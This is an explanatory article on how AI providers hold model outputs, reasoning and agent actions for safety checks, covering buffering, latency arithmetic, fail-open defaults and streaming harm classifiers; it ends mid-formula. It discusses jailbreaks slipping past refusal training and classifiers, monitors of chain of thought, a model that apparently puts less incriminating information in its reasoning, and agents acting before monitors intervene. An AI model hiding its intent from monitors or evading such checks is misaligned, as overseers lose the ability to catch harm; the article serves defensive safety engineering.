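# Holding AI Outputs, Reasoning and Actions for a Safety Check Before Release

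## What it means to hold an AI's output before release

A company that runs an AI service can show users the model's words as the model produces them, or hold them until a safety check clears them. Holding output is one layer of protection around large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The company can also hold the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and the actions it takes on someone's behalf, such as running programs or spending money. Holding takes time and sometimes stops harmless work, but without it, some harmful material gets out before any person or program has looked at it.

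A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most chat services stream the output, showing tokens on the screen while the model is still producing the rest. Release is the moment when text reaches the user or an action takes effect in the world. The checker decides whether a release may go ahead. It can be a person or a fixed rule, but it is usually a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful.

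### One harmful sentence, four arrangements

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how the poisoner in a famous murder case escaped suspicion for so long. The chatbot writes twenty sentences, and the first three are ordinary history. The fourth gives a poison, a lethal dose and a way to hide the taste, and the other sixteen go back to the trial. How much of this answer the user sees depends on where the provider has put the safety check.

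If the provider holds the whole answer, the user sees nothing until the model has written all twenty sentences and the checker has gone through them. The user then gets all of it or none of it, so blocking the dose also blocks the harmless history. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to a safety toolkit for software developers, describes this as the default and notes that it makes users wait longer. NVIDIA chose the same default for its own toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. OpenAI also holds answers selectively. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay the stream for a user who seems to be breaking its policies, and if the check fails, no tokens appear. The guide suggests that developers add a loading spinner. ChatGPT users may see a notice that an extra check is running. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, the notice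 does not by itself mean that the company thinks they broke a rule.

A provider can instead hold the answer and release it in pieces. A release buffer stores finished tokens until they make up a chunk, such as one sentence, and the checker then passes or stops the whole chunk. If the checker stops the fourth sentence, the user reads the first three, each a little late, and then the text ends. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *SentGuard*, in which the checker works on one sentence while the model writes the next. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does something similar by default. According to its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service buffers one or more chunks and scans them before sending them on. The user waits less than if the provider held the whole answer, but the checker has to judge the fourth sentence without having seen the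 sixteen that follow.

The faster option is to show the output as it is generated and run the checker alongside. The user may then read harmful content, such as the name of a poison or the dose, before the checker stops the stream. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay an "exposure window", and OpenAI's toolkit guide warns that offending content "may briefly appear". Developers who build on Claude receive the partial text followed by a marker that a classifier has stopped the stream. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that this arrives as a successful response, so software that only watches for errors will miss it.

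Under the last arrangement, nothing interrupts the answer. The user reads all twenty sentences and can copy them. An automated system or a person may later review the conversation and act against the account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's strongest public model, lists the possible measures, from additional monitoring to a ban. Some products can also withdraw an answer already on the screen.

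Holding a whole answer and releasing it in chunks are both checks before release if each part is checked before it appears. A checker that runs alongside the stream, or a review the next day, is a check after release. It can stop further output, lead to someone being punished, or allow what has already appeared to be withdrawn or corrected, but the reader has already received the text being checked.

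Real services mix these approaches. In some higher-risk uses of Astra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network, for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When they find one, the system pauses the stream and a separate check decides whether to resume or block it. The poisoning answer would then start streaming live, be held around the fourth sentence, and perhaps also lead to an account review.

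### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A false block is a harmless output or action that the checker stops. A miss is a harmful one that it lets through. Most classifiers trade one against the other through a threshold. Yu and colleagues write the rule for their sentence checker like this:

block if p(unsafe | question, text so far) ≥ η

Here p is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text is unsafe, and η is the threshold that the provider sets. A lower η catches more poison recipes but also more history essays. No setting prevents both missed recipes and wrongly caught essays, because no classifier separates the two groups perfectly.

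A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shows the trade-off between catching harmful requests and allowing harmless ones in a working system. OpenAI reports that Astra, with its safeguards on, failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, about half the 33.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures combine the models' own refusals with blocks imposed from outside, and they come from a deliberately difficult set of requests.

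Blocks are rarer in everyday traffic because most people ask for nothing dangerous. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. When they blocked a request, a less capable model answered instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on a newer set of checkers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or one in 2,000.

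In other words, the system blocked about one request in 2,000. The two figures use different units, and neither separates mistaken blocks from correct ones.

If a checker breaks or times out, a service can hold back every output (failing closed) or let every output through (failing open).

### Why check a model that already refuses

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a second check on the output is still useful, mainly because people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around that training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3%, Sol 5.8%, and GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the new family, 73.8%. OpenAI ran these tests on the models alone, without the production classifiers. Attacker programs had written the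 prompts to defeat earlier models, which probably exaggerates the progress, and the failure rate for ordinary users will be much lower. Still, 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks got past the company's best refusal training.

Classifiers can close much of such a gap. In tests that Anthropic published in February 2025, 86% of advanced jailbreak attempts succeeded against a Claude model without classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them.

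A second safety layer adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first. If a model produces harmful answers to 8.5% of attacks and a checker misses one in ten harmful answers, 0.85% of attacks succeed when the two kinds of failure are independent. If the wording that gets past the model also gets past the checker, the figure stays close to 8.5%. This is why OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. The 0.85% figure is a best case, because an attacker who can try repeatedly will look for wording that gets past both layers.

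Models sometimes give harmful answers even when nobody is attacking them. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, assembled 12,837 harmful answers to train a checker, and 160 of them, about 1%, followed harmless prompts. This figure does not estimate the rate in normal use, because the team built the collection to be rich in harmful text. A filter that checks only the prompt is unlikely to catch these cases, yet *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) observes that most safety classifiers treat harm as a property of the prompt. Checking only the start of an answer is not enough either, because Li and colleagues found the harmful words spread roughly evenly from start to finish, and fewer than half the sentences in the harmful answers were themselves harmful.

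External checks also have a commercial advantage, because a provider can change them for one group of customers without changing the model. For example, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small group of cybersecurity defenders, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The checks can also take little computing power. Anthropic says its newer classifiers add about 1% to computation, because a lightweight probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier.

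### Answers, reasoning and actions

Text causes harm when someone reads it. If a check flags a dangerous dose after the user has read it, the user still knows the dose. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes checking answers token by token, therefore says the safety breach occurs when the unsafe text appears, even if the service intercepts the answer afterwards. Holding text does limited damage, because a three-second delay doesn't change the answer's content.

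Reasoning differs from an answer because the user may never see it. Many current models write a chain of thought, or working-out, before they answer. OpenAI does not make Astra's raw chain of thought available through its external interfaces, so a lethal dose that appears only there reaches no customer. Checking the reasoning is useful mainly as early evidence of what the model is about to write or do, and the check should hold back the answer or action that follows. This evidence can mislead in both directions. A model may mention the dose in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer, and stopping that answer would be a false block. A model may also write reasoning that shows no sign of the harmful answer or action that follows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If a product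 displays the reasoning, that reasoning needs the same protection as any other text.

Actions come from agents, which are models that use tools to run code, send messages, edit files or make purchases. OpenAI's examples of what can go wrong include unauthorized transactions and data loss. A user can restore an edited file from a backup, but a password that an agent has posted in public stays exposed, and a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. A check that runs even a second after such an action may be too late to prevent harm, which may also fall on people who never used the service.

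An action is in one way easier to judge than an unfinished sentence. A payment's amount and recipient are fixed before it goes out, so the checker does not have to guess the rest. But whether the payment is harmful may depend on the context, such as whether the user asked for it. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra therefore reads the conversation and the chain of thought as well as the actions. It runs alongside the agent's work and can pause or end a task, but OpenAI warns that "harmful actions can occur before it intervenes". After a pause, OpenAI may ask people using ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, to review the action before the task continues.

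### Why stock trading is a useful comparison

Stock markets faced a version of this problem before AI companies did. Trading programs send orders faster than people can review them, and a completed trade is hard to reverse. Since 2011, US law has required brokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach the market. These pre-trade checks test an order's price, its size or its effect on the firm's total exposure. Some are aggregate limits, which cap the total across many orders, because a thousand small orders can do as much damage as one enormous order. Markets therefore have about fifteen years of experience with mandatory checks under severe time pressure, including what they cost and how they fail. The comparison is closest for an agent's purchases and other countable actions. It is weaker for text, because a program can compare an order's size with a fixed limit, but a text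 such as a history of a poisoning has no comparable number.

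## How a release buffer works and how much delay it adds

The delay a release buffer adds depends mostly on how much text the developer checks at a time and whether the model keeps writing during the check. In one published simulation, a buffer added 36 milliseconds to a complete answer, too little for a user to notice. With larger chunks or an overloaded checker, the delay can reach several seconds.

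### From token to verdict

In the poisoning example, the tokens enter the buffer one at a time, and the software waits until it has enough to close a chunk. Yu and colleagues close a chunk at the punctuation that ends a sentence. NVIDIA's toolkit closes one after a set number of tokens, and AWS's service for agents does so after a set number of characters. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of 50 characters, or about nine English words, and shows that a setting of 3 splits the greeting "Hello, I am an Agent" into "Hel", "lo, ", "I am" and so on. Counting makes the delay predictable but can cut a sentence in half. A sentence rule avoids that, but the length of a chunk then depends on how the model writes, and a long block of code may contain no sentence ending.

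The checker reads the closed chunk together with some of the earlier text, because "two spoonfuls should be enough" is harmless in a soup recipe but alarming in a discussion of poisons. SentGuard, the checker that Yu and colleagues built, receives the user's question and the whole answer so far, so it rereads the earlier chunks at every check. For an answer of 16 ten-token chunks, the checker reads 10 tokens, then 20, then 30 and so on up to 160, for a total of 1,360 tokens instead of 160. A server can avoid most of the repeated work by storing its earlier computations. It can also give the checker only the most recent text, but the checker then no longer sees the beginning of the answer.

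The checker usually either releases the chunk or blocks it and ends the answer. SentGuard's training data also includes an "uncertain" label, which an operator can treat as a reason to keep watching or to step in. *Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a design for "ask a question" boxes on public websites that require no login. Its checker can flag an answer and still let it through, and the system then saves the exchange as a labelled example for training later checkers.

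Redaction removes the offending part and releases the rest. Microsoft has a filter for personal information that can report a detected item as redacted. Redaction works well for a phone number, because the rest of the paragraph usually makes sense without it, but less well for dangerous instructions, where the harm may come from several sentences together.

The application can also ask the same model for a new answer or reroute the request to a different model. Portkey, a company whose software connects applications to AI models, suggests both as responses to a failed check, and says that a retry can include a modified prompt to guide the model towards an acceptable answer. Anthropic reroutes requests when it falls back from Fable 5 to a less capable model. Either option roughly doubles the wait if the first answer was nearly complete. Both are also awkward if the user has already read part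 of the first answer, because the new text must continue from that part or replace it on the screen.

Blocking text from display does not necessarily remove it from the conversation history. Chat applications usually resend earlier messages to the model with each new question, so a blocked message left in the history goes back to the model on every later turn. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's safety toolkit, therefore tells developers to add messages to the history only after they pass the checks.

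### What the settings guarantee

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails holds the whole answer unless the developer turns on streaming. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes three main settings for streaming. The chunk size is the number of new tokens that the software collects before each check, 200 by default. The context size is the number of tokens from the previous chunk that the checker sees again, 50 by default. The last setting, `stream_first`, determines whether the user receives the tokens before the check (True, the default) or after it (False).

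With these defaults, the first check covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. The user receives each token only once. The overlap lets the checker process both halves of a sentence that crosses the boundary, but the system cannot take back the first half, which the user already has. The overlap is also only 50 tokens long, so if the poisoning answer names the poison at token 140 and gives the dose at token 210, the second check includes the dose but not the name of the poison.

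By default, streaming is off, and the user sees nothing until the checker has read the entire answer. If a developer turns streaming on to make the service feel faster but leaves `stream_first` at its default of True, the user sees every token before it is checked. The toolkit then guarantees only that the stream will end after a failed check. A harmful sentence at the start of a chunk stays on the screen while the model writes the rest of the 200 tokens and the check runs. At 20 tokens per second, that is about ten seconds. With `stream_first` set to False, the user never sees a blocked chunk but must wait for each chunk to fill and pass the check.

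NVIDIA's blog post *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains the feature confusingly. It says that checking by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", but its sample configuration shows users tokens before checking them. NVIDIA also concedes that objectionable text might already have reached the user, and leaves the application's developer to deal with it.

NVIDIA's post recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as spotting invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make it easier to miss a violation that spans two chunks. These chunk sizes are large compared with many answers. An answer of 160 tokens, the average in Yu and colleagues' test, would not fill a 200-token chunk. With `stream_first` off, the user would get that answer in one piece at the end, as if streaming were off.

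OpenAI's toolkit can hold the whole answer or stream it live, but it has no setting for holding the answer one chunk at a time. When it streams, the checks on the user's question still finish before the answer begins. Streaming is therefore as safe as holding the answer when the checker recognises the question as dangerous, but it gives much less protection against a dangerous answer to an ordinary question.

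Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own filter. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the default streaming mode collects text in a buffer, runs the filter, and sends each chunk to the user only if it passes. The alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and checks it afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 170 words and enough to include instructions for poisoning someone.

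Microsoft illustrates the delay with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model begins the song, and its tokens are sent immediately. A later message marks a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters as protected material, and the stream ends. Each such message includes the position up to which the filter has finished checking. A developer could rebuild the buffer in the application by hiding everything beyond that position, but this would give up the speed that the asynchronous mode is meant to provide.

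Microsoft first offered the Asynchronous Filter as a preview to customers it had approved for modified filtering. A newer Microsoft guide, *Content streaming*, lists it as available to all customers. Microsoft suggests it for internal tools and creative writing, and recommends the default for applications that cannot remove text after showing it, such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

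Some developers switch for reasons unrelated to risk. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a popular programming library, passes on users' advice to choose the Asynchronous Filter when text arrives slowly and in big chunks. This fixes the jerky display, but the text is no longer checked before release. The page also recommends a function that smooths the display without changing the filter. Similarly, Assuncao's design holds the whole answer until it passes the check, then replays it in its original small pieces so that it looks like an ordinary live stream, although the user still has to wait for the whole answer first.

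Other services check the full response, either after or before the user receives it. When Portkey streams a response, it runs the checks after the stream has ended and reports the result in an extra message, so the checks can't control what the user sees unless the application itself hides the text. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's system for customer-facing agents, which checks the request before the agent starts and the finished response before the customer gets it. The customer has to wait for both checks in each exchange, which is one reason the team decided against having a medium or large reasoning model judge every message.

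### When the checker gives no verdict

All of these guarantees assume that the checker is working. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The developer receives an ordinary success code, and an error in the response marks the content as unfiltered. Microsoft's default mode therefore fails open, even though it normally checks all text before release. To make it fail closed, the developer must check for the error and withhold the text.

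OpenAI's toolkit also fails open by default. If a check cannot run, for example because the developer entered an invalid name for the checking model, the software continues as though the check had found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", though many engineers would take that name to mean the opposite. A stricter option raises an error when a check cannot run.

Assuncao promises that a blocked answer leaks "exactly zero tokens", but the design lets its safety components fail without stopping the service. The promise therefore covers only answers that the checker has judged harmful, not answers it failed to judge. Unlike those components, the database switch that can shut down the whole service fails closed.

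If the check fails closed, a fault in the checker takes the whole chatbot offline, including for the vast majority of users who asked for nothing dangerous. Failing open keeps the chatbot running without the check, and the model's own refusals still give some protection. This is a good argument for failing open in a shopping assistant, but a poor one for a model that could give expert help with a biological weapon. The provider is also slower to notice a fault when the check fails open, because the chatbot looks normal, whereas an outage brings complaints within minutes.

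### Calculating the delay

Let c be the number of tokens in a chunk, v the number of tokens the model writes per second, g the number of seconds one check takes, and N the number of chunks in the answer. The model takes c/v seconds to write a chunk and N × c/v seconds to write the answer.

Suppose first that the model stops after each chunk and waits for the verdict. Every check then adds its full length to the answer:

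added delay = N × g

A better arrangement lets the model write the next chunk while the checker reads the last one. If g is shorter than c/v, each verdict arrives before the next chunk is complete, so the checker is always ready in time. Only the final check has no writing to hide behind:

added delay = g

If g is longer than c/v, the checker falls further behind with every chunk. The lag grows by the difference between the two times, once for each chunk after the first:

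added delay = g + (N − 1) × (g − c/v)

When the checker is slower than the model, the user receives text at the checker's speed. A faster model barely helps, because finished chunks pile up in the buffer. Kavumba and colleagues make the relevant comparison, between their checker's average decision time and the model's time per token.

These formulas give the delay at the end of the answer. The user notices something else as well, the time before anything appears. With a buffer that checks before release, the first text arrives after

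c/v + g

seconds, while holding the whole answer makes the user wait N × c/v + g. Both leave out the time the model needs to process the question before it starts writing, which is the same in either case.

### SentGuard's latency replay

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers from their test data at five writing speeds, from 20 to 320 tokens per second. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds on average. They compared pausing to check each chunk, running the checks while the writing continued, and checking once at the end.

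Pausing added 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds at every speed. With overlap, the added delay was only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At that speed, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so a 36-millisecond check finishes before the next chunk is written. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a chunk in 31.25 milliseconds, so the checker falls another 4.75 milliseconds behind with each chunk. The formula gives a total delay of about 107 milliseconds, while the replay gave 102.5. The difference is exactly one 4.75-millisecond step, so the team seems to have counted one fewer chunk boundary.

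The table sets these results beside the waits for the first text, which follow from the formulas.

| Tokens per second | Time to write the answer | First text, ten-token chunks | First text, whole answer held | Added at the end, with pauses | Added at the end, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 s | 536 ms | 8.04 s | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 80 | 2 s | 161 ms | 2.04 s | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 160 | 1 s | 99 ms | 1.04 s | 576 ms | 36 ms |
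| 320 | 0.5 s | 67 ms | 0.54 s | 576 ms | 102.5 ms |

In the replay, a single check at the end and the overlapped buffer both add 36 milliseconds to completion time, but they differ greatly in how long the user waits to see any text. At 20 tokens per second, the buffer shows its first sentence after about half a second, while holding the full answer leaves the screen blank for 8 seconds. Without any check, the first token would appear after 50 milliseconds.

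The first wait probably matters most to a human reader. An adult reads about four words a second, so a ten-token sentence takes around two seconds to read, and by then the next one has usually arrived. But some answers go to a program that can't start until it has the complete text. In that case, holding the whole answer adds only the 36 milliseconds, and the checker can examine the full text at once.

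The replay also simplifies by using an average check time and chunks of about ten tokens, while real sentences vary in length. At 160 tokens per second, the model writes a five-token sentence in 31 milliseconds, before a 36-millisecond check of the previous sentence has finished. This lag disappears during the next long sentence, so it should do little harm unless the model writes many short sentences in a row.

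NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings from 20 real requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first token took 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without, where the wait ranged from 0.4 to 7.4 seconds. NVIDIA ran the test with `stream_first` set to True, which sends text to the user before checking it, so the difference doesn't show how much time checking in chunks saves. With that setting off, the user would also have to wait for the first 200 tokens, which take two seconds to generate at 100 tokens per second.

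### Slower and faster checkers

A checker takes longer when it reasons in writing before giving its verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites measurements by Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), who found that unrestricted reasoning increased a checker's response time by 170.7%. The increase was 34.9% when the reasoning was limited to one sentence.

As an illustration, applying these percentages to SentGuard's 36 milliseconds gives checks of about 97 and 49 milliseconds. At 20 tokens per second, both fit within the half-second the model takes to generate a chunk, so the user would hardly notice the difference. At 160 tokens per second, the 49-millisecond check still fits and adds 49 milliseconds to the answer. The 97-millisecond check does not fit, and the lag builds up to about 620 milliseconds over 15 chunks. Doubling the chunk length to 20 tokens would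 stop the lag from building up, but the first text would arrive about 60 milliseconds later.

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before release. A checker that takes 36 milliseconds would be too slow for this. If the model paused for each check, 160 checks would add almost 6 seconds. If checking overlapped with writing, the checker could keep up only with a model writing fewer than 28 tokens per second. ADTGuard instead attaches a small module, with about 16 million trainable parameters, to the model that is writing the answer. The module reads activations that the model has already computed, so nothing has to process the text a second time. SentGuard, by comparison, is a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. However, ADTGuard needs access to the inside of the model, which a developer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

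A buffer can also save time and money when it blocks an answer. In Yu and colleagues' tests on five conversation datasets, SentGuard stopped harmful answers after the model had written 5% to 27% of the text, depending on the dataset. This saved 64 to 451 tokens per answer compared with checking at the end. At 20 tokens per second, 451 tokens take more than 22 seconds to write. Microsoft charges customers for the tokens a model generates before the filter stops it, so stopping earlier also lowers the bill.

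### What happens when the checker is busy

So far the checker has been free whenever a chunk arrived. In a real service, many users share it, and a chunk may have to queue. If a checker handles one request at a time and needs 36 milliseconds for each, it can handle 27.8 requests per second. The simplest formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a chunk's arrival to its verdict:

mean time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

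At 25 requests per second, the average delay is 1/(27.8 − 25) seconds, or about 360 milliseconds. The check takes 36 milliseconds, and the chunk spends the other 324 waiting. The average delay rises much faster than the request rate, from 73 milliseconds at 14 requests per second to 129 milliseconds at 20 and 1.3 seconds at 27.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that the length of a check varies a good deal. If every check took exactly 36 milliseconds, the average at 25 requests per second would be about 198 milliseconds instead of 360. Large services also process texts in batches, which the formula ignores. The exact figures will therefore be wrong for any particular system, but delay still rises steeply near full capacity in all of them.

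Smaller chunks use up the checker's capacity sooner. An answer split into 16 chunks needs 16 checks instead of one. At 25 checks per second, the checker could handle 25 answers per second if each were held whole, but fewer than two if each were split into 16 chunks. Checking a short early passage takes less computation than checking a complete answer, so the real difference is less than sixteenfold. Even so, a provider that switches from holding whole answers to checking each sentence will probably need considerably more checking capacity.

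Queueing also undoes the benefit of overlap when the model writes chunks faster than the checker can process them. At 20 tokens per second, a chunk takes 500 milliseconds to write, so a checker that averages 360 milliseconds per verdict can keep up on average. At 80 tokens per second, the model finishes a chunk every 125 milliseconds and the checker falls behind. If every verdict took the average time, an answer that took the model 2 seconds to write would end with a delay of about 3.9 seconds.

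In a service that fails open, a long queue can also let harmful text through. Under the same simple model, about 6% of checks would take longer than one second at 25 requests per second, compared with 0.04% at 20 per second. If the service stopped waiting for a check after one second, the buffer would release that 6% of chunks without a verdict, and the user would see nothing unusual. A service that fails closed would cut off the same share of chunks, nearly all of them harmless.

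The provider can shorten the delay by adding spare capacity. A second identical checker on the same queue would cut the average delay at 25 requests per second from 360 milliseconds to about 45, and almost no check would reach the one-second limit.

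## How a checker judges text that is not finished

A checker that runs while the model is still writing must judge an answer from only part of it, and a provider can't fix this by buying more checking capacity. Checkers that do very well on finished answers can do badly on partial ones. Since 2025, several teams have trained checkers on unfinished text instead, and the best of these catch most harmful answers within a sentence or two, though they also stop some harmless ones.

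### Why training on whole answers fails

Suppose two answers both contain the sentence "The poison had no taste, so the doctors suspected nothing." One goes on to describe the trial, and the other gives the dose. Most training data has a single label for each complete answer, so the same sentence is labelled "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that if both endings are equally common, ordinary training pushes the checker towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening, even though the opening is harmless. Kavumba and colleagues add that copying the final label to every word would teach a checker to treat "I", "The" and "This" as harmful whenever they begin a harmful answer.

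Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to judge complete answers, then had it judge the same kind of answers as they were written, token by token. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a checker catches most harmful texts and most of its alarms are correct. Averaged over harmful and harmless answers, F1 fell from 92.75 to 78.60. The checker still caught 98% of the harmful answers, but it stopped 37% of the harmless ones, up from 7%. F1 fell by only 7 points for a version with half a billion parameters, so a bigger checker does not solve the problem.

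Early text still contains useful evidence. One harmful answer in the same work begins by explaining that poaching is illegal, then shifts with "However, for those who are determined". The checker learned to give weight to such shifts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* finds that partial responses contain most of the evidence about whether an exchange is safe.

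### Tokens, sentences or whole answers

A token such as "overdose" means little by itself, and waiting for the whole answer is slow, so Yu and colleagues chose the sentence as a compromise. They compared SentGuard with the other kinds of checker on five sets of test conversations. The whole-answer checkers had to judge each answer repeatedly as it grew. The table gives the average over the five sets.

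| Checker | Designed to judge | Harmful answers flagged within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | Sentences | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | Tokens | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | Whole answers | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard (7B) | Whole answers | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| LlamaGuard 4 (12B) | Whole answers | 58.1% | 11.5% |

On finished text, SentGuard's average F1 of 88.7 is about the same as the best whole-answer checker's 88.5. On unfinished text, the whole-answer checkers again fail mainly through false alarms. On the set that includes the models' reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 95.3 on complete responses, but it flags 45% of the safe ones at some point before they are finished.

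The table slightly overstates SentGuard's lead because one of the five test sets, where that lead is largest, comes from the same collection as its training data. Without that set, SentGuard flags 90.7% of harmful answers within two sentences and the token checker flags 77.8%, with nearly equal false alarms. The measure also gives full credit for an alarm in the first two sentences even if the harmful part comes later, so it cannot distinguish a well-timed alarm from a premature one.

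Most of SentGuard's advantage seems to come from its training data. The team trained it on answers cut off after different sentences, with more cuts around the point where the harm began. On one test set, a version trained only on complete answers flagged 61% of harmful answers within two sentences, and adding the partial answers raised this to 89%. The size of the underlying model hardly mattered, as versions with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters came within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

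### Labelling the point where harm begins

Training on partial text requires labels that show where an answer turns harmful. Wei and colleagues note that a label for the whole response does not show this, and people often disagree about the exact token.

Li and colleagues first tried asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words. They also tried comparing the word probabilities of a safety-trained model with those of an uncensored one. Neither method gave sensible labels when they checked by hand. They settled on a simple rule that labels the content words in a harmful sentence, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful and ignores words like "of" and "the". The rule is crude, because it labels "water" and "glass" as harmful if they appear in a recipe for poison.

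Their Streaming Content Monitor is trained on these labels and on the label for the whole answer. Training penalizes contradictions, such as classifying an answer as harmful but none of its tokens as harmful. In use, the monitor counts the tokens it classifies as harmful and stops the answer when the count reaches k. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. The team suggests a low k for children's services and a higher one for customer support. When the monitor stopped a harmful answer, it had processed 18% of it on average. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 score of 97.45.

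Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has become the usual baseline for later work. Qwen (2025) used a labelling method that takes more computation. For each token in a harmful answer, several language models continue the text from that point, and Qwen's whole-answer checker judges the results. If it rates at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate for the start of the harm. But models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless text, so a larger model then judges the text so far without guessing what comes next. Qwen labels the first token that fails both tests, and every token after it, as harmful.

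Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only after two unsafe tokens in a row. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the whole-answer version of the same size. Qwen also asked people to mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers, and the checker's first alarm fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. But Kavumba and colleagues report that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers, so a checker that always raised the alarm in the first sentence would have scored higher.

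Kavumba and colleagues do not look for a boundary at all. Their checker, StreamGuard, forecasts how harmful the finished answer is likely to be:

V(question, text so far) = average harm score of the likely continuations

Four language models each write four continuations of the same partial answer, and a safety checker scores all sixteen to produce the training targets. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions yet, but most continuations would, so the forecast is high. An opening such as "The" gets a low forecast even if the original answer became harmful. On the same 813 answers, StreamGuard missed 4.9%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size. On a set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%.

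Forecasting harm helps most when tokens go straight to the screen, because a checker that waits for explicit harm will act slightly too late. If a buffer holds the text, the checker can let the model finish the sentence and judge what it wrote. Blocking on a forecast is harder to justify in that case, since the model might still have refused or changed direction.

### Alarms that come too early

For *NExT-Guard*, human annotators marked the first explicitly harmful token in 300 answers. Both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop the answers before that token. The paper attributes this to overfitting: the checkers had learned to react to individual keywords instead of the context. Stopping a harmful answer early does no damage, but reacting to keywords also leads checkers to block harmless text. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of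 a checker that stops a text about preventing overdoses at the last word of "how to overdose".

*NExT-Guard* uses no token labels. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team compared these features on safe and unsafe texts, kept about 32 that best distinguished the two, and added up their strength at each token. The alarms came close to the points that people had marked. This evidence on timing is more convincing than the paper's claim of greater accuracy. The paper reports an average F1 of 84.3 on answers, against 77.0 for the best token-trained checker, but this lead comes almost entirely from one of three test sets, where the scores were 88.8 and 63.7. On another set, *NExT-Guard* was behind by 3.4 points.

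FreoStream adds a second check to a fast token checker. When the fast checker flags an answer, another copy of the model predicts roughly how the text will continue, reasons about it and judges whether it is safe. The system blocks the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. Wang and colleagues tested this on four collections of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the answers. FreoStream wrongly blocked 7.20%, compared with 28.37% for the Qwen checker of the same size and 11.41% for one more than ten times larger. Without the second check, FreoStream wrongly blocked 28.71%. Adding the second check slightly increased the share of jailbreaks let through, from 12.03% to 12.51%.

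The model keeps writing while FreoStream works out its second verdict, which can take up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In a service that streams live, the user would keep receiving suspicious text unless a buffer held it until the verdict arrived.

### How repeated checks multiply false blocks

A checker that reads an answer once has one chance to block it by mistake. A checker that reads it after every sentence has many. If each check wrongly blocks harmless text with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance that N checks block a harmless answer at least once is

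1 − (1 − f)^N

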